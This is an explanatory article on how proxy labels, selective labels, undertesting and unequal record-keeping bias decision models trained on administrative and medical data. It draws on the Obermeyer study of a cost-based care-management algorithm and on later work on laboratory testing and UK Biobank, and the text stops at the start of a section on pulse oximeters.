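# Proxy and hidden bias in administrative and medical data used to train decision models

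## How records of people become training data

Administrative data are the records an organisation makes while running a service, such as a school's exam results, a tax office's file on a person's income, or a hospital's log of visits and blood tests. Governments, hospitals and schools also use these records to train decision models, which are programs that predict something about a person, such as whether a patient will fall ill or a jobseeker will find work, so that somebody can act on the prediction. The habits of the institutions that made the records and the inequalities of the society around them pass into the model. This is often called "biased data", a term that covers several faults needing different remedies. Some of these faults do not show up in an ordinary test of accuracy.

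### Why the records exist

ADR UK's *What is administrative data?*, a guide from a British partnership that opens public records to researchers, describes administrative data as information created when people use schools, the health service, the courts or the benefits system. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Quality Assurance of Administrative Data (QAAD)* (2015) lists registration, transactions and record-keeping as the usual purposes of collecting it and treats statistics as a secondary use. Most files come from agencies that had to pay, check up on or look after someone.

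Medical records are kept for several reasons at once. Medicare, the American public insurer for older people, required hospitals to submit diagnoses and procedures as machine-readable codes. *The Role of Electronic Health Records in Advancing Genomic Medicine* describes how researchers later used those billing codes to work out who had which disease. In *Enhancing Standardized and Structured Recording by Elderly Care Physicians*, an interview study, Dutch doctors who look after elderly patients said they write things down for the patient's care, but also to secure funding, satisfy the inspectorate and protect themselves against complaints. "You do write down a lot just in case," one of them said. Research was a low priority for them when keeping records.

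Administrative data are attractive for training models because they already exist, often cover years, and link facts about people to what happened to them later. They also include people who would never answer a survey, since anyone who goes to school, pays tax or sees a doctor enters the data automatically (Oliver, 2024, *Two sides of the same coin*). In *Statistical challenges of administrative and transaction data* (2018), David Hand accepts these advantages but finds a problem with nearly every one. He calls administrative data "data exhaust", meaning what remains after an organisation has used the information for its own operations. Records reach a database through a complex social process, so "all the data" may not represent the population. Definitions also change for operational reasons, so a series on unemployment benefits can jump when the benefit rules change, even if unemployment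 does not. In England and Wales, police records and the national crime survey sometimes show crime moving in opposite directions because they define crimes and victims differently.

These problems have not slowed the adoption of decision models. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) lists hospital models that warn of sepsis, school models that flag likely dropouts and tools that sort jobseekers for caseworkers. More than 60% of Americans live in places where judges consult a risk score before trial.

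### From a fact to a decision

A hypothetical patient, a fifty-year-old woman, has had diabetes for three years without knowing it. Her clinic wants to use a model to find people with undetected diabetes and offer them a check-up.

Inequality can affect a patient's illness itself, before anyone records it. If poor food and night work made diabetes more common in her neighbourhood, even perfectly accurate records would show that higher rate.

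Diabetes enters a patient's record only after she sees a doctor and the doctor orders a test. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, note that the date beside a diabetes code is when the disease was diagnosed, not when it began, and that the billing code for a visit may reflect reimbursement rules more than the reason the patient came. They also analyzed the records of 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals and found that for 118 of 174 laboratory tests, the timing of the test predicted three-year survival better than the result did. Patients with a normal white blood cell count at 4 am had a lower survival rate (85.4%) than patients with an abnormally high count at 4 pm (91.4%). Doctors rarely order blood tests in the middle of the night unless they think the patient is very ill, so the time of a test partly records their judgment. Agniel and colleagues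 regard this as useful information, and it is useful for predicting survival. But if doctors suspect serious illness more readily in some patients than in others who are equally ill, a model that relies on test timing will learn that difference too.

Excluding patients with sparse records does not solve this problem, because it leaves a sample skewed towards sicker patients. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) examined the records of 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetics. Patients in class 4 of the anaesthetists' health scale (severe disease) had about five times as many days with laboratory results as those in class 1 (healthy).

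The developer then chooses a label, the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict, and features, the recorded facts it uses to do so. The clinic cares about whether a patient has diabetes, but the file contains a diabetes code. *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) describes this gap in social science terms, as the difference between a construct, which nobody can observe directly, and its operationalisation, the observable thing that stands in for it. *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021) gives an example where the gap is wide: an employer measures "employee quality" by past salary, which marks down anyone whom earlier employers underpaid. Features have the same weakness. According to *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2017), neither the label nor the features in health data perfectly measure what they should.

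The fourth step is training. In the notation of *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025), each person has an outcome *Y* and features *x*, which may include a protected attribute *a* (a characteristic such as sex, race, origin or disability on which the law restricts unequal treatment). The training program searches for a function *f* whose predictions *f(x)* are as close as possible to the labels in the file. Our patient has no diabetes code, so she serves as an example of a healthy person. Training can also introduce faults, for instance when a developer fits one model to groups that differ medically. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) mentions research suggesting that HbA1c, the standard blood measure for diabetes, varies in complex ways with ethnicity and sex.

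The last step is the decision, which in the simplest case means that the clinic sets a threshold and invites everyone whose score exceeds it. Women who resemble our patient get low scores, so they are neither invited nor tested, and next year's records will again show few cases among them.

### Testing a model

Suppose the clinic tries its model on 200 people from two groups and compares the scores with the files. The numbers are invented.

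| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 100 |
| High score, diabetes in file | 40 | 16 |
| High score, no diabetes in file | 10 | 4 |
| Low score, diabetes in file | 5 | 8 |
| Low score, no diabetes in file | 45 | 72 |

The base rate is the share of a group that has the outcome, here 45% in Group A and 24% in Group B. The true positive rate is the share of people with the outcome whom the model predicts to have it, which is 40 of 45 (89%) in Group A and 16 of 24 (67%) in Group B. The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom the model wrongly predicts to have it, which is 10 of 55 (18%) in Group A and 4 of 76 (5%) in Group B.

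The model is calibrated across the two groups, meaning that the same score has the same meaning in both. In each group, 80% of high scorers and 10% of low scorers have diabetes in their file. AUC is the probability that the model scores a random person with the outcome above a random person without it, counting a tie as half. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, and the model's is 0.85 for Group A and 0.81 for Group B.

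A score can be perfectly calibrated while its error rates differ considerably between groups, and this happens in practice. An investigation by the news organisation ProPublica, cited by Baumann, found that COMPAS, an American tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, wrongly classed Black defendants as high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Yet Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at roughly the same rate, a finding that *Algorithmic Fairness*, a worked analysis of the COMPAS data, sets out to replicate. When base rates differ, an imperfect score generally cannot have both calibration and equal error rates, so someone has to decide which matters more.

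### Five problems that look alike

*ProbLog4Fairness* (Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues, 2025) uses small diagrams, with arrows from causes to effects, to show the main ways data become biased. *A* is the protected attribute, *X* the true features and *Y* the true label. A tilde marks the recorded version, so *Ỹ* is the recorded label. The diagrams cover label bias, measurement bias and historical bias, and help to define the first three problems below.

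A *proxy label* is a recorded outcome that stands in for the one that matters, as when an American health programme used patients' costs in place of their needs. A proxy does little harm to fairness if it is equally inaccurate for everybody. It becomes label bias when the error depends on the group. In the diagram, the recorded label *Ỹ* then has arrows from both the true outcome *Y* and the group *A*. For a yes-or-no label, the probabilities P(*Ỹ* | *Y*, *A*) describe the distortion completely. In an example from Adriaensen and colleagues, a lender turns down 10% of the people in a poor neighbourhood who could repay, so an applicant who could repay has a 0.9 chance of a loan there and a 1.0 chance elsewhere. Past decisions are especially risky labels because their errors can depend on the group, as St George's medical school in London found with a program that imitated its earlier admissions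 decisions.

*Unequal measurement* means that an institution records the same fact more fully or more accurately for one group than for another. Suresh and Guttag give the example of doctors who miss a condition more often in women, so that a larger share of women with the condition have no diagnosis on record. When the diagnosis is used as the label, this is another source of label bias. When unequal measurement affects a feature, the arrow from *A* runs to the recorded value *X̃*, and the true label still depends on the true value *X*. For example, measuring job stability by days worked in the past three years counts against women who took maternity leave, although their jobs may be just as stable.

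*Recorded inequality*, which Adriaensen and colleagues call historical bias, is real inequality that the data records accurately. For example, discrimination holds down a group's income, the lower income causes more missed loan payments, and the lender correctly records both the income and the missed payments. An Austrian model of jobseekers' prospects, which gave women lower scores, raised this problem. More careful record-keeping cannot settle whether to act on such a prediction, because that depends on what the decision is for.

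With *selective labels*, the outcome is missing for everyone whom an earlier decision screened out. For example, a court learns whether a defendant reoffends on bail only if a judge granted bail. In a toy case from *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026), a decision-maker accepts only one type of applicant, and everyone accepted turns out well. Retraining on the accepted applicants pushes the model's single parameter to the top of its permitted range, because the data include no rejected applicants whose outcomes could lower it.

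A *proxy feature* lets a model infer a protected attribute it was not given. In a segregated city, for example, a home address can reveal ethnicity. Even a proxy that is accurate and relevant can allow other faults in the data, such as label bias, to make the model unfair. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) reports experiments that added increasing amounts of label bias to several datasets. Unfairness grew steeply where the features revealed the protected attribute well. In two datasets with weak proxies, even the largest amount of label bias made no significant difference.

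A single dataset can have several of these problems at once. Bail records, for instance, combine selective labels with a proxy label, since they show arrests rather than crimes. It is still useful to separate the problems because they need different remedies, as Suresh and Guttag illustrate with a story. An engineer's smile detector works badly on women because its training data include too few of them, and adding more pictures of women reduces the problem. A colleague tries the same remedy on a model that rates women as weaker job candidates, but nothing changes because the labels are human ratings, and the new records carry the same prejudice as the old ones.

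### Why the fault stays hidden

Developers normally set aside part of their data before training and test the finished model on it. This test can detect a model that has memorised its examples, but it cannot detect a fault that affects all the records, because the held-back records come from the same doctors, tax inspectors or teachers as the rest.

According to the invented clinic's files, its model is right about 85 people in Group A and 88 in Group B, so it looks slightly better for Group B. But if doctors missed 16 cases of diabetes in Group B, all among the low scorers and including our patient, then the model's errors on those 16 people were counted as correct predictions. Group B then has 40 people with diabetes, of whom the model found 16, so its true positive rate is 40%, not the 67% calculated from the files. Its accuracy for Group B falls from 88% to 72%. The model is also no longer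 equally calibrated for the two groups, since 30% of Group B's low scorers have diabetes, compared with 10% of Group A's.

Adriaensen and colleagues found experimental evidence of the same effect. They used data from an earlier study in which people guessed from personal details whether students would pass an exam, after being primed in a way that biased their guesses against male students. The actual exam results were also available. Adriaensen and colleagues trained models on the biased guesses. Their own method, which models the bias explicitly, beat the standard methods for making a model fairer when the models were scored against the exam results. The standard methods appeared to do better when the models were scored against the biased guesses, so a developer who had only those guesses would have picked the wrong model.

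Selective labels also undermine tests of a model against recorded outcomes, because they leave out cases on which the model might fail. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026), a study of predicting neurological recovery, warns that scoring a model only on patients with a known outcome can misstate its performance, since earlier human decisions determined who those patients are. For the other patients, the study uses expert judgements of what would have happened, which it describes as imperfect. When the data accurately record an existing inequality, testing against recorded outcomes does not reveal it as an error, because the labels are correct.

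In general, an algorithm can't estimate the bias from the biased records alone and subtract it. Adriaensen and colleagues point out that when a program has to learn both the classifier and the size of the bias from the same biased data, more than one answer fits equally well. For example, a clinic would see 24 diabetes codes in Group B if 24 people had diabetes and doctors found them all, or if 40 had it and doctors missed 16. In their experiments, Adriaensen and colleagues assume that the rate of bias is known. Where it isn't, they suggest estimating it from a small set of cases with both the biased and the correct label.

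## Health costs used as a stand-in for health needs

Many American hospitals and insurers run care management programmes for their sickest patients. Enrolled patients get extra primary care appointments and a team of nurses who help coordinate their treatment. The programmes are expensive, so hospitals and insurers use models to decide whom to enrol. By industry estimates, these models score about 200 million people in the United States each year. One of the most widely used models predicted the cost of each patient's care in the coming year, and hospitals read the score as a measure of how much help the patient needed.

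Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), found that this proxy label put Black patients at a large disadvantage. The researchers had the model's features, label and scores, and medical records of what happened to the patients afterwards, whereas outsiders who study commercial models usually have to guess how they work.

### The model and its patients

Everyone in the study was a primary care patient at one large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. Of these, 6,079 described themselves as Black and 43,539 as white with no other race or ethnicity. All had insurance, about 71% from commercial insurers and the rest from Medicare.

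The model's features came from each patient's insurance claims for the previous year and included age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medications and detailed costs, but not race. The label was the patient's total medical spending in the following year. The hospital's system automatically selected patients for the programme if their predicted risk was above the 97th percentile. If a patient scored above the 55th percentile, the system sent their primary care doctor information and a prompt to consider enrolment.

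### Calibrated for cost but not for health

Obermeyer and colleagues tested the model's calibration across the two groups. In their notation, a model passes if

E[*Y* | *R*, *W*] = E[*Y* | *R*, *B*]

where *R* is the risk score, *W* and *B* stand for white and Black patients, and E[*Y*] is the average of some outcome *Y*. The equation leaves open which outcome to use, and the result depended on it.

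The model predicted costs well for both Black and white patients. At the median score, later costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. In the top 5% of scores, they were $35,541 and $34,059. An auditor with only the insurance claims would therefore have found almost nothing wrong.

The model failed when its scores were compared with patients' health. At the 97th percentile of risk score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Laboratory tests and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score. Their HbA1c was 0.6 percentage points higher, a difference that earlier medical research associates with a 30% difference in the death rate.

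The researchers then simulated a programme without this gap. They compared white patients above the threshold with Black patients below it and swapped them whenever the Black patient had more chronic conditions, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. With the threshold at the 97th percentile, the Black share of selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

A real model would probably not reach 46.5%, because the swaps use illnesses recorded during the year the model has to predict and never give a place to a sick white patient below the threshold. The figure is best read as a measure of how much illness the score missed in Black patients.

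### How equal illness leads to unequal spending

Black patients in the study had 58% more active chronic conditions than white patients (1.9 against 1.2 on average), but their care cost only 12% more ($8,442 against $7,540 a year). *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm that Guides Health Decisions* (2019), an earlier abstract of the same research, explains that Black patients were sicker, which raised their costs, but this was partly offset because their care cost less than that of equally sick white patients.

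Care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and $1,144 less when the specific conditions were the same. Black patients had lower costs for inpatient surgery and specialists, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

Suppose two people have equally severe diabetes and the same insurance. One sees a specialist every three months. The other can't get time off work and misses the appointments. Unless the second patient ends up in hospital, the insurer pays less for that patient's care, and a model trained on spending will give the patient a lower score.

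Earlier research suggests several causes of the gap, though the study does not measure how much each contributes. Poor patients have more trouble with transport, child care and time off work, even when insured. Race can also have a direct effect, through how doctors treat Black patients and how much those patients trust doctors. In one trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a white doctor, those with a Black doctor accepted significantly more of the recommended preventive care.

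### A perfect prediction that ranks patients wrongly

An invented example shows why better prediction does not solve the problem. A hospital spends $2,000 a year on each chronic condition a Group A patient has, but only $1,500 on each one a Group B patient has. Its model predicts every patient's cost to the dollar.

| Patient | Group | Chronic conditions | Predicted and actual cost |
|---|---|---|---|
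| 1 | A | 5 | $10,000 |
| 2 | A | 4 | $8,000 |
| 3 | A | 3 | $6,000 |
| 4 | B | 5 | $7,500 |
| 5 | B | 4 | $6,000 |
| 6 | B | 2 | $3,000 |

If the care programme has two places, patients 1 and 2 get them. Patient 4 has five conditions but loses a place to a patient with four. Patients 3 and 5 have the same score, although patient 5 is sicker. The model is perfectly calibrated for cost, and a test on held-back records would show no errors.

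More data or a more powerful training method cannot improve on a perfect prediction. A model that overestimated the cost of every Group B patient by a third would do worse on the accuracy test but would rank all six patients correctly by need.

### Predicting one thing while hoping for another

Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021) argue in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B* that a model trained on a mismeasured proxy can reproduce racial bias and spread it to many more decisions, and that this kind of bias is harder to detect than others. In the hospital's case, A is cost and B is need.

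The argument is easy to write down. Let *N* be the care a person needs, in dollars, and *C* the amount the insurer spends. The difference between them is *e* = *C* − *N*. The best possible prediction of cost from features *x* is then

E[*C* | *x*] = E[*N* | *x*] + E[*e* | *x*].

If *e* is unrelated to the features, the last term is the same for everyone and the scores still rank people by need. If people with certain features receive less care than they need, the last term lowers their scores.

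Leaving race out of the features did not protect Black patients, because the model could still use the previous year's bills, which reflected the lower spending on their care.

*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) suggests that social scientists have worried less about errors in outcomes than about errors in explanatory variables, perhaps because they assume that a proxy differs from the true outcome only by random noise. In practice the error often varies by social group. Obermeyer and colleagues note, for example, that hiring models predict supervisors' ratings, which can reflect the supervisors' prejudices, and that readmission rates count against hospitals that serve poor patients.

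Insurers record cost very accurately, but cost is an inaccurate measure of health need. In that sense it is a mismeasured label, although the abstract *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm that Guides Health Decisions* distinguishes this case from mismeasured labels and attributes the bias to the choice of label. The two descriptions are compatible, but the choice of label is the more useful focus, because the model would be just as unfair if the insurer's cost records were perfect.

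### Changing the label

To test whether the label was the problem, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way but with different labels, using two thirds of the data and again excluding race. The first predicted total costs, the second predicted avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up during the year. The table describes the patients in the remaining third of the data whom each model placed at or above the 97th percentile of risk.

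| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The three models are similar by the usual standards, and a developer could defend any of them. Predicting chronic conditions instead of total costs captures 4.4 percentage points less of the costs and 4.3 points more of the illness, but it nearly doubles the Black share of the high-risk group.

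Doctors had the final say on many enrolments but did little to correct the model's mistakes. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing patients at random within each band of similar scores, at the hospital's actual enrolment rates, would have given 18.3%, and the difference was not statistically significant in the paper's test. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each band would have given 26.9%.

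The researchers had no contact with the developer until they finished this analysis. The developer then repeated it on its national data, which covered 3,695,943 commercially insured patients, and found the same problem. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients with the same scores. The researchers suggested keeping the features and the training process but replacing the label with an index that combined predictions of health and cost. The new label reduced the excess to 7,758 conditions, a fall of 84%.

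That is a large improvement from a single change, but the test favoured the new label because it measured bias in chronic conditions and the label itself included health information. An independent measure of health might have shown a smaller reduction in bias.

### Objections to replacing cost

Cost is the right outcome to predict when an insurer is setting aside money for next year's claims, and the model predicts it well for both groups. Ziad Obermeyer told *Scientific American*, in *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, that cost is an efficient summary of a person's health needs, is available in many datasets and requires no cleaning. The Society of Actuaries, an American professional body, judged ten of the most widely used models by how well they predicted cost.

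Saving money is a weaker reason to predict total costs when the model decides who gets extra care. Care management programmes aim to save money mainly by preventing crises that put people in hospital, and they increase spending on primary care and help at home. A manager who cared only about savings would therefore have reason to predict avoidable costs instead. In the experiment, predicting avoidable costs raised the Black share of the high-risk group from 14.1% to 21.0%, so a good part of the disparity does not help save money either.

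Predicting health itself requires deciding whose goals the model should serve. Abebe and Kasy (2021) argue in *Fairness, equality, and power in algorithmic decision making* that discussions of fairness should ask who has the power to choose an algorithm's objective. Here the developer and its customers, not patients, had that power.

A count of chronic conditions is also flawed, because it omits illnesses that no doctor has diagnosed. *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021), a guide for organisations that use such models, concedes this and adds that even blood pressure readings are missing for patients who never come in.

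This objection weakens the case for the remedy more than it weakens the original finding. If doctors miss more illness in Black patients, the true gap at the 97th percentile is wider than the recorded 4.8 conditions against 3.8. But a model trained on recorded conditions would still underestimate the needs of people with undiagnosed illnesses, and the 84% reduction excludes those illnesses.

The hardest objection is that the sickest patients may not be the ones who benefit most. A nurse's phone calls may do little for someone with advanced, untreatable disease and a great deal for someone whose diabetes is merely out of control. The benefit to a person with features *x* is

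τ(*x*) = E[*Y*(1) − *Y*(0) | *x*],

where *Y*(1) is the person's health with the programme and *Y*(0) the person's health without it. The records contain only one of these for each person, so no column in the file can serve as the label. Obermeyer and colleagues say openly that health systems assume the neediest patients will benefit most, and their study adopts this assumption. It shows that the model failed at the task the health systems had set, but it does not show how much healthier Black patients would have been with more places.

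Trying to predict benefit can also go wrong. *AI pitfalls and what not to do* describes a hospital model that predicted how long patients would stay, so that case managers could concentrate on those with short predicted stays. The hospital defined benefit as faster turnover of beds. Patients from poorer neighbourhoods tended to stay longer, so the model would have directed case managers away from them. The developers abandoned the model before anyone used it.

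### Reviewing a label

The *Playbook* turns the study's lessons into a four-step procedure: list the organisation's models, screen each for bias, retrain or withdraw the biased ones, and set up a permanent team to repeat the work. Organisations check the label during the screening step.

A reviewer first asks which variable the model predicts, and finding out can take persistence. In the guide's example, the head of a health team says that the model predicts "risk", and only the developer's promotional material specifies that this means total medical spending over one year. The reviewer then asks which decision the score informs and what an ideal model would predict for that purpose. Obermeyer and colleagues use "actual target" for what the model predicts and "ideal target" for what it should predict. They recommend writing the two side by side, with a judgement of how likely the difference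 is to harm some group.

Their list includes a clinic model that predicts missed appointments. The clinic wants to identify patients who will choose not to come, but the label also counts people who could not get there. Another model is meant to predict new disease but predicts a billing code, which depends partly on the doctor and the hospital.

The reviewer then plots the average of the ideal target against the patients' scores, with a separate line for each group being compared. A gap between the lines means that the groups have different average needs at the same score. The guide recommends a statistical test at the threshold where the decision is made, and several versions of the chart, because no single variable captures need. For the cost model, the researchers replaced the number of chronic conditions with HbA1c, cholesterol, blood pressure and other measures in turn, and most of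 these measures showed that Black patients were sicker at most levels of risk.

The right test also depends on the decision. Calibration matters most for a care programme because places are scarce, and giving one to someone who doesn't need it takes it away from someone else. The true positive rate matters more in an emergency department, where a quick first assessment uses few resources and missing a critical illness is dangerous. One academic hospital asked emergency doctors and nurses to list the conditions they would least want to miss. The reviewers translated the list into diagnoses and test results and found that the existing triage score caught critical conditions much more often in white patients than in Black patients.

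All of this depends on someone deciding what the model should predict. Obermeyer and colleagues warn that no automated check can reveal a wrong target. They suggest collecting new data or no longer using the model if the records contain nothing close to the ideal target.

### What has changed since 2019

When the study came out, eight large American insurers, two hospitals and the Society of Actuaries declined to comment to Scientific American. The developer, which the study does not name, was already working with the researchers. They hoped to introduce better labels in a future version of the model, so the 84% reduction comes from an experiment, not a product in use.

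By 2021 several organisations had opened their models to review. The *Playbook* thanks Blue Cross Blue Shield of North Carolina, Harvard Pilgrim Health Care and the emergency department of Brigham and Women's Hospital, among others, and mentions work with regulators and accreditors on guidelines. But its before-and-after figures come from the 2019 experiment. Guidance for developers now covers the choice of label too. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models*, which was tried out on models of hospital readmission, uses the cost model as its example of label bias and asks whether the prediction target is "an appropriate proxy for patient health care outcomes or needs".

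There is much less public evidence of changes to the models that hospitals and insurers use. In June 2026, the American health policy organisation KFF interviewed Obermeyer about the industry's progress for the podcast episode *Is AI (Still) Biased?* (2026). A month later, KFF's *Guardrails for AI in Health Care* (2026) described the rules for AI in medicine as still being written. The financial incentive to model spending also remains strong. In another episode, KFF's *AI* (2026), Toyin Ajayi, co-founder of the health care provider Cityblock Health, estimated that about 60% of investment in health care AI goes to billing, coding and risk adjustment, and only a fraction to delivering care.

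## Unequal testing, diagnosis and note-taking in medical records

A count of illnesses is a fairer label than medical spending only if doctors find and record illness equally well in everyone, and often they don't. A doctor may never order the test that would reveal a disease, or an instrument may measure a patient's blood inaccurately. A laboratory formula may adjust a result by race, and two similar patients may be described very differently in their notes. But some groups really are sicker than others, so a difference between their records does not prove that the testing or recording was biased. It usually takes a second measurement to tell which explanation is right.

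### Tests that nobody ordered

Developers of models that predict sepsis or hospital infections usually take the label from laboratory results. Many patients have no result for the relevant test, and developers commonly label all of them as healthy. Training only on tested patients would discard much of the data and produce a model that may not work for untested patients.

*Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (Chang, Sjoding and Wiens, 2022) examines how labelling untested patients as disease-free affects a model. Let *y* be 1 if a patient has the disease and *t* be 1 if a doctor orders the test. If the test is accurate, the label in the file is *ỹ* = *y* × *t*, which is 0 for every untested patient. Suppose 100 people in each of two groups have an infection, and doctors test 80 of them in Group A and 60 in Group B. The file will show a third more infections in Group A.

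A sicker group should get more tests, so unequal testing rates can be appropriate. Chang and colleagues therefore use *disparate censorship* to mean any difference in testing rates between groups, and *undertesting* to mean a lower rate among people with the same risk of disease.

*Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias* (Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues, 2024) compares how often Black and white emergency patients were tested at two American teaching hospitals, one in Boston and one in Ann Arbor, Michigan. From 878,134 visits, the researchers paired those by Black and white patients with the same age, sex, main complaint and triage score (a nurse's rating of urgency), which left 235,830 visits. The table gives the share of matched visits in Boston that included each test.

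| Test | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| Complete blood count | 63.0% | 61.3% |
| Metabolic panel | 63.2% | 61.7% |
| Blood culture | 10.3% | 9.5% |
| Troponin | 17.2% | 19.3% |

The differences in Michigan were similar. In Boston, the gap in blood count testing was 9.1 percentage points before matching, and comparing similar patients removed most of it. The remaining gaps are small, but the one in blood cultures could matter because common definitions of sepsis depend on that test and Black patients were about 8% less likely to get it. Black patients were more likely to get a troponin test, which checks for heart damage, so a model of heart damage trained on these records could err in the opposite direction from a model of sepsis.

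The study cannot show which testing rate was right. Doctors may have undertested Black patients for infection or overtested white patients. Patients with the same complaint and triage score can also differ in ways the matching missed. Triage scores can themselves be biased, but the results were similar without them.

Test results offer a clue to whether doctors test groups unequally. If doctors demand stronger signs of illness before testing one group, the patients they do test from that group should be sicker and test positive more often. Chang and colleagues suggest threshold tests, a statistical method that estimates for each group how ill a patient must seem before a doctor orders a test.

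### When missing tests harm a model

Undertesting does not always make a model worse for the undertested group. If doctors simply use a higher threshold for testing one group, the cases they miss are the ones that looked least serious. A model can still rank that group's patients correctly by risk if it has enough examples from elsewhere. In simulations by Chang and colleagues, when doctors undertested the lower-risk group, the AUC gap between the groups never exceeded 0.01, even though doctors missed nearly all of that group's cases. When doctors undertested the higher-risk group, the gap grew as testing fell, because that group had most of the cases the model could learn from.

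Undertesting can also cause harm when a disease has different symptoms in two groups, as heart attacks can in women and men. If doctors look for the typical male symptoms, they will miss women at high risk as well as women at low risk, and the order of the model's risk scores will be wrong too.

These results concern ranking. Predicted probabilities are too low wherever cases are missing from the labels, even if the model ranks people perfectly, so a clinic that invites everyone with a predicted risk above 10% would invite too few people.

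Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, propose a training method for such labels. The program first trains a disease model on the tested patients and a second model that estimates each patient's chance of getting a test, given the features and the group. It then repeats two steps until the answers settle:

1. Tested patients keep their real results. Each untested patient gets the disease model's current estimate, say 0.3, in place of a zero.
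2. The program retrains the disease model on these labels. It adds a penalty when the estimated risk, multiplied by the chance of a test, disagrees with the file.

An untested patient with an estimated risk of 0.3 and a 10% chance of being tested had only a 3% chance of having a positive result on file, so the program barely changes the estimate when there is none. If the chance of being tested was 90%, the chance of a positive result was 27%, and the program lowers the estimate more. The absence of a positive result therefore lowers estimated risk less for patients from an undertested group.

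Chang and Wiens tested the method on 5,301 hospital patients, about 90% of whom had a blood culture. They treated the recorded sepsis diagnoses as the truth, then hid some of them using testing rules they had made up. In the main comparison, their method had a median AUC of 0.620, compared with 0.593 for the best of eight alternative methods and 0.633 for a model trained on the full labels. Three of the alternatives had a smaller gap between Black and white patients than their method did, although one of these three ranked patients worse than chance.

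The method assumes that, among patients with the same recorded features, group membership affects who gets tested but not who has the disease. The records alone cannot confirm this. If one group has more disease for a reason missing from the features, the method can misclassify a real difference in disease as a difference in testing. It also provides no information about kinds of patients whom doctors never test.

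### Blood tests for everyone

Researchers can count missed diagnoses directly if they test people whether or not a doctor sees a need. UK Biobank, a British research project, took blood from every volunteer on joining, between 2006 and 2010. Jeong, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Is Not the Disease*, compared the blood test results with the medical records of 186,449 participants. They also trained pairs of models with identical features, one on recorded diagnoses and the other on the blood test results. They then used each model to select 10% of the undiagnosed people for testing.

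| Blood result in the range for | Had no record of the condition | Of these, recorded within five years | Cases missed by training on diagnoses instead of blood results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 19% | 81% | 26% |
| Chronic kidney disease | 32% | 55% | 23% |
| Anaemia | 62% | 31% | 29% |

A single abnormal result does not establish a diagnosis, and a doctor may reasonably ignore a borderline one, but this explains only part of the gap between abnormal results and recorded diagnoses. When general practitioners found low haemoglobin a second time, at least 90 days after the first, only 24% of the patients had a record of anaemia within the following year.

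Anaemia also shows that underdiagnosis is not always more common in the group one would expect. Among participants whose blood tests showed anaemia-range results, 57% of non-white people already had a record of anaemia, compared with 36% of white people. People in the most deprived areas were also more likely to have a record than people in the least deprived. More severe anaemia did not explain these differences. Inherited blood disorders, which are more common in non-white patients, did not explain them either, and accounted for only a small part of the ethnic difference in later diagnoses. Adjusting the labels on the assumption that minority patients' illnesses always go unrecorded would have made this dataset worse.

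When trained on blood results, the diabetes model found 89% of non-white participants with undiagnosed diabetes-range results, up from 32%, while the share among white participants did not change. To find these cases, the model selected 74% of all non-white participants without a diagnosis for testing, and only about 3% of those selected had a diabetes-range result. Some of the extra cases may reflect a difference in the marker rather than the disease, since HbA1c can be higher in South Asian and Black people at the same blood sugar level. A separate glucose test could help settle this.

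Waiting for later diagnoses is a poor substitute for testing everyone. Of the main anaemia models, the one that best predicted future diagnoses was the worst at detecting people who already had low haemoglobin. UK Biobank volunteers are healthier and better off than the general population, so the percentages may differ elsewhere.

### What an empty cell tells a model

Missing tests affect features as well as labels. A developer has to fill the empty cell, perhaps with a normal value or a "not tested" flag. Statisticians call a gap informative when the reason for it is related to what the model predicts. In Jeong and colleagues' data, 99% of the people with blood results in the diabetes range who had taken an HbA1c test in the previous year already had a record of diabetes, compared with 39% of those who had not. A model can learn to treat having had the test as a sign of diabetes, but this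 does not help someone whose doctor never thought to order one.

If testing depends on patients' race or language, so do the gaps in their medical records. Abu Hussein, Pradhan and colleagues (2025), in *Potential source of bias in AI models*, studied this in patients with sepsis using tests for lactate, a blood marker of severe illness. Routine measurements are less of a worry. In *Bias in vital signs*, a model using how often patients' vital signs were measured predicted their ethnicity only slightly better than chance (AUC 0.57), perhaps because nurses take vital signs from everyone.

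### Pulse oximeters and skin colour

A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger, shines light through it and estimates blood oxygen from how much light the finger absorbs. Melanin also absorbs some of the light. Drawing blood from an artery and analysing it is more reliable, but slower and painful.

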